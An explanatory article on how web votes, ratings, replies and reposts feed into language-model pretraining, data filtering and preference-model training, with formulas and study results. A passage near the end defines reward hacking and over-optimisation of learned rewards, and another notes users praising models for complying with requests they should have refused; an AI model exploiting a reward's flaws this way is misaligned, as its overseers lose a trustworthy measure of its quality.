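# Votes, ratings and reactions on the web as a training signal for language models that also learn from their own outputs

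## The loop from web text to model and back, and the claim that human reactions improve it

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Web pages also include readers' reactions. Readers vote posts up and down, give products stars, repost what they like, correct what they think is wrong and mock what they find silly. These reactions can end up in the same collection as the text they concern, as can text that earlier language models wrote and people put online. A model trained on the present web therefore learns partly from earlier models' text and partly from people's reactions to it.

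This repeated training is a self-consuming loop, in which each model learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier ones. Many people expect such a loop to degrade models, because each copies the faults of the last and adds its own. The claim is that human reactions make the models improve instead. People choose which outputs to post and spread, and they mark bad ones as bad, so the next model can learn from their judgement as well as from the text.

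### One answer, once round the loop

Suppose someone asks on a programming forum how to delete inactive accounts from a database, and another member gives the question to a language model. The model drafts a short, tidy answer, but its command lacks the condition that restricts it to inactive accounts, so running it deletes every user in the table. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this error as an example of an omission that a reader can easily miss.

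The member doesn't notice the mistake and posts the draft. Several readers upvote it because it is quick and clear. A day later someone replies that the command will empty the table, and writes out the missing condition. Readers start to downvote the answer, and the member edits it. Months later a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects the page with whatever votes and replies it shows. An AI developer adds the page to the training text of its next model, and someone asks that model to draft a forum answer.

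Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, restricts both the posting of model-written text and the collection of its content for training. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* dates its ban on posts written by language models to 2022, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) extends the ban to people who use a model to reword their own answers. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) mentions block lists, rate limits and gated archives as ways to keep AI developers from taking the content without a licence. The licence also covers reactions, as Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators".

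Reddit, a network of discussion forums, likewise sells Google and OpenAI access to its data. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* gives a reported price of $60 million a year for the Google contract, whose renewal was in doubt in July 2026. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said that language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the contracts suggest that buyers do see value in the data. Companies can thus get the data by contract instead of by crawling, and a contract may deliver the votes in a cleaner form.

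### What the next model does with the page

Developers first split the page into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model processes the tokens in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by lowering the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t in the text. This formula doesn't distinguish safe commands from destructive ones, so the model learns to predict both if both appear on the page.

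The text around a command still matters, though. If warnings regularly follow commands that lack a condition, a model that predicts the warnings well has learned something about which commands are bad. It may still write such commands, because in a context where people tend to make mistakes, the most likely continuation is a mistake. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on machine learning, wrote in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that a model that learns only to produce realistic continuations cannot improve on its training data.

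Developers therefore add fine-tuning, either on curated examples or on preferences. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a 2023 post, describes this sequence as the standard recipe. Training on preferences usually starts with people comparing pairs of outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a preference model that gives any text x a number r(x), its reward, which should be higher for the text that people preferred. They then adjust the language model to raise the average reward of its outputs, often with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps.

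When a web page with votes is used in pretraining, the vote counts and replies are more text for the model to predict. The same page can also be used in preference training, where a heavily upvoted answer and a neglected answer to the same question already form a pair of preferred and rejected examples.

### Feedback that nobody asked for

People in the forum example voted and made corrections without meaning to train a model. Their votes and corrections are implicit feedback, judgements that people leave during ordinary activity. Requested feedback comes from people whom a developer asks to rate or compare outputs. Requests interrupt people and cost money, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas implicit feedback accumulates through ordinary use.

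*LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Its developers trained it first on 4,390 preference pairs built using Reddit votes, and then on human evaluations. Some of the pairs matched a top-rated human comment with a draft from the model itself, and treated the comment as the better reply. Reddit users had not voted on those drafts. Their votes showed which human comments they liked, and the developers assumed that those comments were better than the drafts.

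Implicit feedback is easy to collect, but inaction is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues write the observed signal as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the output and T is 1 if the user was disposed to react. A positive signal requires both, so a zero may come from a user who disliked the output or from one who liked it but did nothing. The disposition to react also varies with the kind of text. People copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a conversation they enjoyed. Wang and colleagues propose a statistical correction, but they tested it by hiding some of the ratings in existing datasets, not on real logs of user behaviour. A forum downvote avoids some of this ambiguity because it is a definite negative, but a score of zero is still ambiguous.

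### Presence, score and reply

The forum page bears three kinds of human judgement, and each reaches training by its own route.

The first signal is that the answer is on the web at all. The member may have thrown away two earlier drafts, which left no trace, and moderators could have deleted the one that was posted. Reposts also count, because a text that people spread appears on more pages and so, unless developers remove duplicates, more often in the training text. People's choices about what to post and keep have already shaped that text, so a model needs no special technique to learn from them.

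Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, build a training method on this trace. They map the responses a community has accepted into a numerical space where similar texts lie close together, and rate a new response more highly the greater the density of accepted responses around it. They also warn against reading acceptance as endorsement, because what persists on a forum depends on its moderators, the platform's design and who is able and willing to take part.

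The vote score is the number of upvotes minus downvotes. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, treats it as a measure of quality on its page about *Stack Overflow*, where it also counts accepted answers, which are the ones the asker picked as most relevant. Unlike presence alone, the score can rank two answers that both survived. But it combines the early upvotes for the faulty command and the later downvotes into one figure, which also depends on when people saw the answer and how many did.

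Replies carry more information than votes because a reply can state what is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish three levels of criticism: explaining how to fix the response, pointing out the problem without explaining the fix, and saying only that the response is wrong. A downvote carries about as much information as the last of these.

To measure how much such criticism helps models improve their responses, they collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a model's response. They kept only objections that would hold for anyone with the same question, which excluded, for example, a user who wanted a recipe to be vegan. Then they had models revise each response, once with the objection and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of their two main models, resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For the much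 smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Those gains probably overstate somewhat how much the corrections help. Another model judged success by whether the revision addressed the objection, which is easier for a reviser that has seen the objection. Its verdicts also agreed only weakly with human annotation, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.24. In a cleaner test with planted errors and artificial objections, the agreement was 0.81 and there was still a gain, from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

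Better revisions do not necessarily lead to better training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for a learning signal in users' replies to models and found a benefit on short questions but none on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly blame automated graders for such disappointing results. In the real conversations where only the revision that drew on the objection had solved the problem, their model judge chose that revision in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

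Another danger is that models may learn to follow criticism even when it is mistaken. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes this risk in training on triples of an input, a criticism and a revised output. Forum replies are often mistaken, and unlike chat feedback, they address the person who posted the answer or another critic, not the model.

### Gwern's case for the loop

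Gwern (2022), in *Model Collapse Won’t Happen*, wrote against a fear that then surrounded DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator: that its pictures would pollute the web and spoil the training of later models. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern's post of 2025, makes a related case for language models. The part of the argument that concerns human reactions rests on four premises:

1. People filter the model outputs that reach the web.
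2. The web records their judgements together with the outputs.
3. Training can extract those judgements.
4. Recognising good work is easier than producing it, so selected outputs can teach a model more than average ones.

Gwern supports premise 1 by answering critics who dismissed impressive machine-made pictures as cherry-picked. He replies that all samples are cherry-picked, and that human ones are usually selected more heavily than machine ones. People also spread, edit and imitate the outputs that turn out well. Premise 2 follows from how people behave online. For example, someone who posts a botched picture under the tag #dall-e-fail has labelled it as a failure. The 2025 post adds votes, comments, reshares and endorsements to these signals, and treats an uncritical citation as a sign of acceptable quality. It describes comments that point out mistakes as especially valuable.

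Premise 3 gets the least argument. A model may not connect a tag with the bad picture next to it, or may not use the connection when somebody asks for a good picture. Gwern's own music experiment gives a small reason for caution, because it used preference learning directly and failed to improve the music, perhaps, as he suggests, because he had too few ratings.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Gwern's example is a person who picks one output out of 1,024. A choice among N equally likely options conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, here 10. Gwern treats this as a ceiling, because a random choice adds no information about quality. Even so few bits could matter. Suppose an old model solves some problem once in 1,024 attempts and a person can recognise the solution. The person then selects a correct output from a set that is almost entirely wrong. A new model that trains on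 many such selections starts from successes that its predecessor reached only by luck. This gain depends entirely on people recognising the correct output, and the first people to vote on the database command did not recognise what was wrong with it.

Readers will always miss some errors. If these are random, Gwern thinks they do little more than increase the computing needed. He points to image classifiers that still mostly work when 99% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are scrambled, provided that a core of correct ones remains. If the errors are consistent, he argues that a model can learn any pattern regular enough for a critic to notice. Later models will learn mangled hands as a trait of DALL·E 2 pictures, much as they can learn melting watches from Salvador Dalí without drawing every watch that way. Users can then request that style or leave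 it out.

That argument is strongest for visible quirks. The missing condition in the database command appears in fluent, ordinary prose, and without the reply that exposed it, there would be little basis for classifying it. Gwern notes that detection models identify generated faces by artefacts that people cannot see, and something similar may hold for text, though recognising that a machine wrote a passage does not show that the passage is wrong.

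Other parts of Gwern's case could be true even if votes and comments contributed nothing. He argues that old outputs may preserve information from datasets that no longer exist, or store the results of long computation, such as chess moves that a search program found. He also argues that findings of model collapse, in which successive models get worse as they train on earlier models' outputs, do not apply to real training, because no developer discards all real data and trains only on random outputs.

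### The same loop, with worse readers

Sceptics expect errors to compound. A mistake that readers miss enters the next model's training text, that model repeats it on more pages, and the repetition starts to look like agreement. Voting may not stop this if people reward the wrong things, such as a confident tone, a joke or an early post. Users' preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) formalises a loop in which users pick one of several outputs, the next model trains on the picks, and the users' preferences shift towards what the models produce. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), human selection can do harm when several models train on one another's outputs.

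*Model Collapse Won't Happen* ends with a further reason to doubt premise 1, although Gwern raises it as a worry about culture, not training. He writes that attention becomes scarce when content is infinite, and he equates attention with selection. Beautiful generated images already disappear down the feed before anyone saves or sorts them. If outputs multiply faster than readers, a growing share of the text that the next crawler collects will be posts that nobody has judged.

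## How votes and comments enter a language model's training text

Readers have voted on only a small part of the web, so a developer who wants to use votes in pretraining has to decide how to use the existing scores and how to handle pages without any. Developers have used scores to select, sort and label text, and some comments stay in the training text as more words to predict. Whether a score helps depends on how often good texts and bad texts each receive a high one, and a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

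### What a score adds to imitation

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the collection, and let h mean that x received a high vote score. The probability of x among the high-scoring texts is then

p(x | h) = p(x) · p(h | x) / p(h).

The denominator is the same for every text, so p(x | h) ∝ p(x) · p(h | x). Selecting by score therefore multiplies each text's share of the collection by its chance of scoring high.

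Suppose a forum holds 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones get high scores. Then 120 correct answers and 160 wrong ones score high. A model that reproduced the whole collection exactly would be right 20% of the time, and one that reproduced only the 280 high-scoring answers would be right 43% of the time.

The gain comes entirely from the ratio between the two rates, here three to one, which turns odds of 1:4 into odds of 3:4. If correct and wrong answers scored high equally often, selection would not change the share of correct answers. If readers preferred wrong answers, with 20% of correct ones and 60% of wrong ones scoring high, only 8% of the high scorers would be correct. In the original example, the threshold also removes some correct answers, 80 of the 720 it discards.

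Plain imitation does not benefit from the votes. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model matches p(x), which does not include them. Even if readers voted with perfect judgement, a model trained on all 1,000 answers without their scores would still be right 20% of the time.

The position of the score relative to the answer matters because a language model writes from left to right. If the score comes after the answer, the model learns to predict the score from the answer, which is p(h | x), but it still writes its own answers from p(x). If the score comes first, the model learns p(x | h), and a user can ask for a good answer by starting with a high score. A developer can still use a score that comes last by having the model write several answers and keeping the one with the best predicted score. Developers use preference models in a similar way, and can train them on pairs built from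 votes.

### Karma as a filter

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to filter WebText, the training collection for its language model GPT-2. According to a note published with the model's code, OpenAI included only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for its vote score. It took the score as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny", and expected better text than in Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages.

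The votes applied to the link as a whole, and OpenAI used them only to choose pages, so the filter gave the model no information about whether a page came from a post with 3 karma or 3,000. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that GPT-2 scored 55 F1 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. This is good evidence that a model could learn a lot from WebText, but it does not separate the effect of the karma threshold from the effects of collection size and model size.

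This kind of filter is hard to scale up. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts GPT-2's training text at 40 gigabytes. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on language models with openly documented training data, describes a web pool of 9.7 billion documents and 36.5 trillion bytes after cleaning, roughly 900 times the size of GPT-2's training text. Reddit users have probably linked to only a small part of that pool.

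Developers still filter directly by score in smaller collections where every item has one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation of the same models, describes such a filter for Stack Exchange, the network of 186 forums that includes Stack Overflow. The developers kept questions that had an accepted answer and dropped any question-answer pair in which the question had fewer than 3 votes or the answer fewer than 5. They used the remaining pairs in mid-training, a late stage in which developers continue pretraining on better text. The pairs made up 0.5% to 0.7% of the tokens in the experimental mixtures that included them.

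The deletion command from the forum example could pass this filter if it had five votes on the day of the snapshot. Early readers who liked its brevity might supply those votes before anyone notices the missing condition. Acceptance is also a weak safeguard because, as *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) points out, an accepted answer is not always the best one.

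### Extending the votes to pages without any

To score the rest of the web, developers train a classifier on a small set of highly rated text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) is a project that compares ways of selecting training text. For its classifier, it took questions from ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and joined each to its top-scoring answer. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the page at least three comments.

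These threads supplied half of the 200,000 positive examples, and OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, supplied the other half. The negatives were 200,000 examples of crawled web text. The developers then trained fastText, a simple and fast text classifier, to estimate the probability that a page belongs with the positives, and kept the pages with the highest estimates. Their best version used single words and pairs of adjacent words.

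Later projects reused the DataComp-LM classifier or trained a new version of it. *GneissWeb* (2025), another large open dataset, uses the original alongside a classifier of its own, and the OLMo 2 developers applied the original to the web pages in their mid-training mixtures. The *Olmo 3* developers trained a new version and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the positive examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026) still describes the classifier among the methods for scoring data, and notes that its positive examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, not encyclopedias or books.

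A few hundred thousand examples can in this way influence which of trillions of tokens a model trains on. In *Olmo 3*, web pages make up 76% of the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mixture. The developers sorted these pages by topic and classifier score, then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In one illustrative case, the bottom 40% are dropped and the top 5% are included seven times. This amounts to training on p(x) · w(x), where the weight w(x) depends on the classifier's score instead of on p(h | x).

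The classifier estimates whether a page resembles popular ELI5 threads and synthetic instructions more than ordinary web text, not how readers would vote on it. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "ELI5". The list also includes "assistant.", "Generate" and "AI", which probably come from the synthetic instructions. A filter that people often describe as based on Reddit karma may therefore also favour pages that read like a chatbot's output, including pages that a chatbot wrote.

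The classifier also misjudges some texts. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained one on the same positives and reports that many texts with an estimated 100% probability of high quality were noisy or nonsensical, while many with 0% were well formed and informative. The second error occurs because the negatives are ordinary web pages, some of them good, so good pages that resemble ordinary web pages score badly.

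Even a classifier of this type that works well would miss the error in the deletion command, because its score depends on words and the safe and destructive versions share nearly all of them. Little of whatever the ELI5 voters knew about the truth of particular answers can carry over to a page on another subject, but their preference for clear, direct explanations carries over much more easily.

Votes are also no longer the only signal used to select training text. The OLMo 2 developers combined the classifier with a second one, trained on more than 400,000 web pages that Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct had labelled. GneissWeb's own classifier likewise learned from synthetic text and from text that a language model had rated for educational value. For most of the web, then, what enters pretraining depends partly, and indirectly, on human votes and partly on an earlier model's output.

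### Scores as order and as labels

A developer who has scores can also keep all the text and use the scores to indicate which parts people preferred. The simplest way is to sort the text, which doesn't require including the scores themselves. For LLaMA, released in 2023, Meta sorted the answers under each Stack Exchange question from highest to lowest score. A model trained on many such pages learns that the top-rated answer usually comes directly after the question. When a user later types a question, the model starts writing in that same position. Sorting adds nothing when a question has only one answer.

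CTRL, a 2019 language model, was trained on text that began with a code, and for product reviews the code included the star rating. A user could then ask for a five-star or a one-star review. The stars are people's ratings of the product, so asking for five stars produces praise that may be well or badly written. A rating works as a label for the quality of a text only when people are rating the text itself.

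In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training, in which a model learns from text marked with its rating so that a user can later ask for highly rated text. They split documents into sentences, or into lines for computer code, and computed a reward for each segment. They put a "good" marker before each segment whose reward was at or above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others, then trained the model as usual with the markers as extra tokens. The model learned from both kinds of segment, and the researchers began with the "good" marker when they generated text.

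The rewards behind these labels came from automatic scorers, not voters: a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information, and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. The models were small, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. In 4,096 samples from each, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The researchers scored the samples with the same classifier that had labelled the training text, so the result shows that the model learned the classifier's distinction, but not how far human readers would agree with it.

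They also compared labelling, or conditional training, with filtering, and kept the number of training tokens equal by repeating the documents that passed the filter. Filtering reduced unwanted text almost as well, and did better for Python style. But on two of the three tasks, it moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The researchers used closeness to GPT-3, a much larger model, as a measure of general ability, which somewhat favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. On a separate test of writing working programs, filtering did better than conditional training. A third method weighted each segment by e^{R/β}, where R is the segment's reward and β sets how strongly the weight depends on R. It reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the model considerably less able.

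Using feedback from the start of pretraining worked better than adding it halfway through. On personal information, conditional training throughout pretraining lowered the average score to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best result from ordinary pretraining in the first half and training with feedback in the second. Conditional training did not make the models safe against determined users. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, it was still finding prompts that drew out worse text after ten rounds.

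Nothing in the formula prevents vote scores from replacing the automatic scorers, but the experiments point to a practical difficulty. Conditional training worked substantially better with a marker on each segment than with one marker on a whole document, and a vote applies to a whole post. The upvotes on the forum answer would put a "good" marker on both the destructive command and the clear explanation around it, and the later downvotes would put a "bad" marker on both. Most of the text in a pretraining collection also has no forum votes. That may be manageable, since Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 (2023), whose developers got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the data.

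### What collection leaves of a reaction

A vote can serve as a label only if it stays attached to the text it concerns. A web page's code places the vote count beside the post and nests each reply under the comment it answers. Standard text extraction removes that code. *Olmo 3*, following DataComp-LM, extracted text from Common Crawl's files with Resiliparse, which strips the markup.

Text extraction usually keeps the words of a reply if the extractor treats the reply as part of the page's content. It may lose the link between the reply and the comment it answers, because in plain text one paragraph just follows another. A vote count may disappear with the buttons around it, or appear as a bare "14" between two paragraphs. A model could learn something from a bare number if a site always put it in the same place, but this is a fragile basis for p(x | h) because a redesign of the site would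 change the placement.

Reposts leave a different kind of trace, the number of copies of a text on the web, which developers deliberately remove. *Olmo 3* reports that 67% of its filtered web documents were exact duplicates. Removing these, followed by two further rounds of deduplication, cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The paper acknowledges that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that deduplication discards it. The team later repeated some pages, but chose them by the classifier's quality score rather than by how often people had reposted them.

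The votes that do reach open datasets come mostly from sources that keep them in separate fields. The OLMo 2 developers took a Stack Exchange database dump, applied their thresholds, and joined each question to its answer with blank lines. The resulting text includes neither the score, which they used for filtering, nor the comments under the answer. If the warning about the deletion command was in such a comment, the text would contain the error without the correction.

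Reddit threads can be altered even more heavily before training. For the mid-training stage of *Olmo 3*, the developers picked forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of a post and a comment as multiple-choice questions. These questions supplied 5.9 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens. In a smaller trial, adding them raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 3 points. This gain comes from what Reddit users knew, as the rewriting removed most of their reactions to one another.

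Licences could supply the feedback data that crawling loses. Stack Overflow's offer to AI developers, described earlier, explicitly includes feedback from users and moderators. The reported price and the fact of access do not establish whether Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI include scores and reply structure. The OLMo 2 developers had the vote on every Stack Exchange answer and used it only as a threshold, but another company with the same data could sort answers by vote, write the vote in front of each answer or ignore it.

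### Comments as text to predict

A model needs no special method to learn from comments that survive extraction. As the forum example showed, learning to predict warnings teaches it something about bad commands without stopping it from writing them. How much it learns depends on how specific the comment is. It can predict "this is wrong because" from the usual tone of forum replies alone, but to predict "it has no condition and will empty the table", it has to detect the missing condition when it processes the command.

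The model gains a better basis for recognising such mistakes, but somebody has to put it to use, for instance by asking the model to criticise its own draft. This gives a reason to expect a benefit but does not measure one.

A comment can add most where the model's own judgement is weakest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on answers with planted errors. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revisions from a smaller model, only one of which had repaired the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the error itself, and in 72.2% where it had needed feedback to do so. The errors that a model cannot fix without feedback are also harder for it to spot, so a developer cannot fully replace human critics with the model's own criticism.

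Most research that directly studies learning from reactions uses people's conversations with chatbots, where a user's next message can show what they thought of the last response. The first difficulty is finding the feedback. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations turn by turn and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Human annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70). Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of these messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

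The feedback is also hard to interpret. Praise turned out to be a poor guide because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, apparently to encourage it. Complaints often express one person's wishes. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, a model judged that only 47.9% of the objections should apply to everyone who asks the same thing, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the judgments sampled.

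Liu and colleagues then tried to train on the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to 20,000 requests that had led to complaints, using either the request alone or the request and the complaint, and fine-tuned older, weaker models on the results. With data from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, Vicuna-7B scored 6.38 on a benchmark of short questions without the complaints and 6.86 with them. On a benchmark of longer and harder requests, it scored 28.0 without the complaints and 23.4 with them, compared with 26.0 before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B's score on the harder benchmark was 51.7 without the complaints and 31.8 with them.

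One of their explanations is that the harder requests are already well specified, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead suspect the graders, and the earlier study's figures give some support for this. In a direct comparison on another dataset, a preference model favoured the response written with the complaint in view 19% of the time when the preference model could not see the complaint, and 48% when it could. So the grader not seeing the complaint explains much of the deficit. But 48% is still less than half, and both sides may be partly right, since a revision can fix what the user objected to and get worse elsewhere.

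A newer method leaves out the rewritten responses. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from a conversation x, a response y and the user's next message o. The model first assigns a probability to each token of y as usual, and then again with o added to its prompt. The difference for the i-th token is

A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, y_{<i}) − log p(y_i | x, y_{<i}),

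where y_{<i} stands for the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive A_i and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. In one example the user wanted only YES or NO, got "YES, water is wet", and complained. The method can then discourage the superfluous words and leave the "YES" alone. It extracts from a plain complaint the kind of fine-grained label that a vote cannot give.

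The formula looks like the earlier one with h replaced by o. But if we know only that a user complained, responses that tend to draw complaints become more probable, by the same rule that favoured correct answers among high scorers. The method avoids this because its prompt includes an instruction to use the message as guidance for the answer. The model must already be able to follow such an instruction, so the method belongs after pretraining.

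Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark tested, mostly by one to three points, for example from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on one test of response quality but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3 hardly changed on most tests. These gains are modest, but the models were learning from complaints about responses written by older OpenAI models rather than their own.

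The specificity of a criticism seems to matter a lot. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used a similar method on problems that require step-by-step reasoning. Training with a critique of each step beat training with a bare right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, and beat training with a model solution by 5.27. Forum comments would probably do worse, because the critiques came from another language model, which, unlike forum commenters, has no incentive to joke or show off. Still, the comparison suggests that a reply naming the missing condition is a better training signal than downvotes, however many there are.

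### Whether a model can exceed the best-rated text

Training a model on high-scoring text makes its output more like that text, but it might seem that the model can't surpass it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raise this concern about prompting in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Prompting a model to behave well may only teach it to imitate a blend of its training texts, without ever exceeding the performance they contain. Asking for a score higher than any in the data has the same problem, because the model has seen no text with that label and has to extrapolate.

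A model can still be right more often than the answers it learns from. Suppose that all the answers in the earlier forum, where 20% are correct, concern one question, and that 30% make the same mistake while the other 50% are wrong in many different ways. A model that is trained on all of them and always gives its most probable answer will repeat the shared mistake. If it is trained only on high-scoring answers, with the same voting rates as before, 43% of its training answers are correct and 21% make the shared mistake. The model then gives the correct answer every time, although most of the answers it learned from were wrong.

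The improvement has two sources. Even without votes, a correct answer that people agree on beats scattered errors. Votes also demote a mistake that many people share, but only if readers find it less attractive than the truth. If both have a 60% chance of a high score, the shared mistake stays ahead by three to two.

Gwern describes a related effect in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. If a developer has a model produce n answers and trains it on the best one, the model learns to perform like n copies of itself working together and makes fewer random errors. Someone or something still has to pick the best answer. For systematic errors, Gwern suggests checks outside the text, such as the search through possible moves that let the game-playing program AlphaZero improve without learning from human champions. Anyone can check the forum answer outside the text too, by running the command on a copy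 of the database and counting the accounts that are left.

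## Preference models trained on votes and reactions

Few questions on the web have a test as simple as running a command on a copy of a database. For the rest, a developer can train a preference model on pairs of answers compared by votes, then use its scores to pick the better of two answers.

### How two comments become a training pair

Suppose two people have answered the question about inactive accounts. The answer with the destructive command has a vote score of 12, and a safe but long-winded one has a score of 3. A developer stores the question with both answers and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. The preference model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r for the question and answer together, instead of probabilities for the next token.

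The Bradley-Terry rule turns two such numbers into a prediction. It assumes that people choose an output from a set with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. With two answers a and b, the probability that people prefer a is

e^{r(a)} / (e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z}).

If a is the answer with more votes, training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

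averaged over all pairs. A model that gives both answers the same reward has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if a is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if a is behind by 2. The strength of the push on the difference is 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)), or 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong. Here, training would push the reward of the destructive command above that of the safe one. Had the developer collected the page after the downvotes, the pair might point the other way.

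The preference model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the two answers. An answer in a busy forum collects more votes than an equally good one in a quiet forum, and comparing answers from the same page removes that advantage. However, rewards for answers to different questions have no common scale.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on votes from Stack Exchange. They found that most posts had only one reply and many replies had no upvotes, so many posts provided no pair of replies to compare. They used posts with at least two replies whose scores differed, and counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

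### Ranking outputs and training on the reward

The simplest use of a trained scorer is to generate N answers and keep the highest-scoring one, as with the predicted vote scores earlier. This best-of-N sampling does not change the language model.

Reinforcement learning does change it, by making highly rated answers more probable. With the penalty for straying from the starting model, a common objective is to maximise

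E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β}.

This has the same form as selection by vote score, which multiplied each text's share of the collection by its chance of scoring high. But the developer can now make the weights as steep as they like by lowering β. A lead of 2 in reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 7 when β = 1 and by almost 3,000 when β = 0.25.

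Steep weights also magnify the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's real quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Picking the answer with the highest reward then raises quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the reward. The errors do more harm when training leads the model to write answers unlike any in the scorer's pairs, where they may be large and all in one direction. Over-optimisation means pushing a learned reward higher after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Reward hacking means exploiting a particular flaw in the reward.

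### Early scorers from Reddit

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built DialogRPT, a set of small models that score conversational replies. They made 133 million training pairs from Reddit comments posted in 2011 and 2012, and 40.7 million of these pairs compared vote scores. Both comments in a pair replied to the same text and appeared within an hour of each other, because early replies attract more feedback. The two vote scores also had to differ by a minimum margin, and a comment with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the worse of the two.

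Other scorers in the set learned to predict how many direct replies a comment would get and how long the conversation after it would run. These two measures had a rank correlation of 0.86, but the vote score had a correlation of only 0.35 with the number of direct replies. Perhaps people who agree with a comment upvote it and see no need to reply. Among replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the vote scorer gave 0.61 to one with a link to a free textbook and 0.17 to "Me too!". A request for a good review paper got only 0.33 for votes but 0.69 for direct replies. A developer who trains on "engagement" therefore has to choose which of these measures to use.

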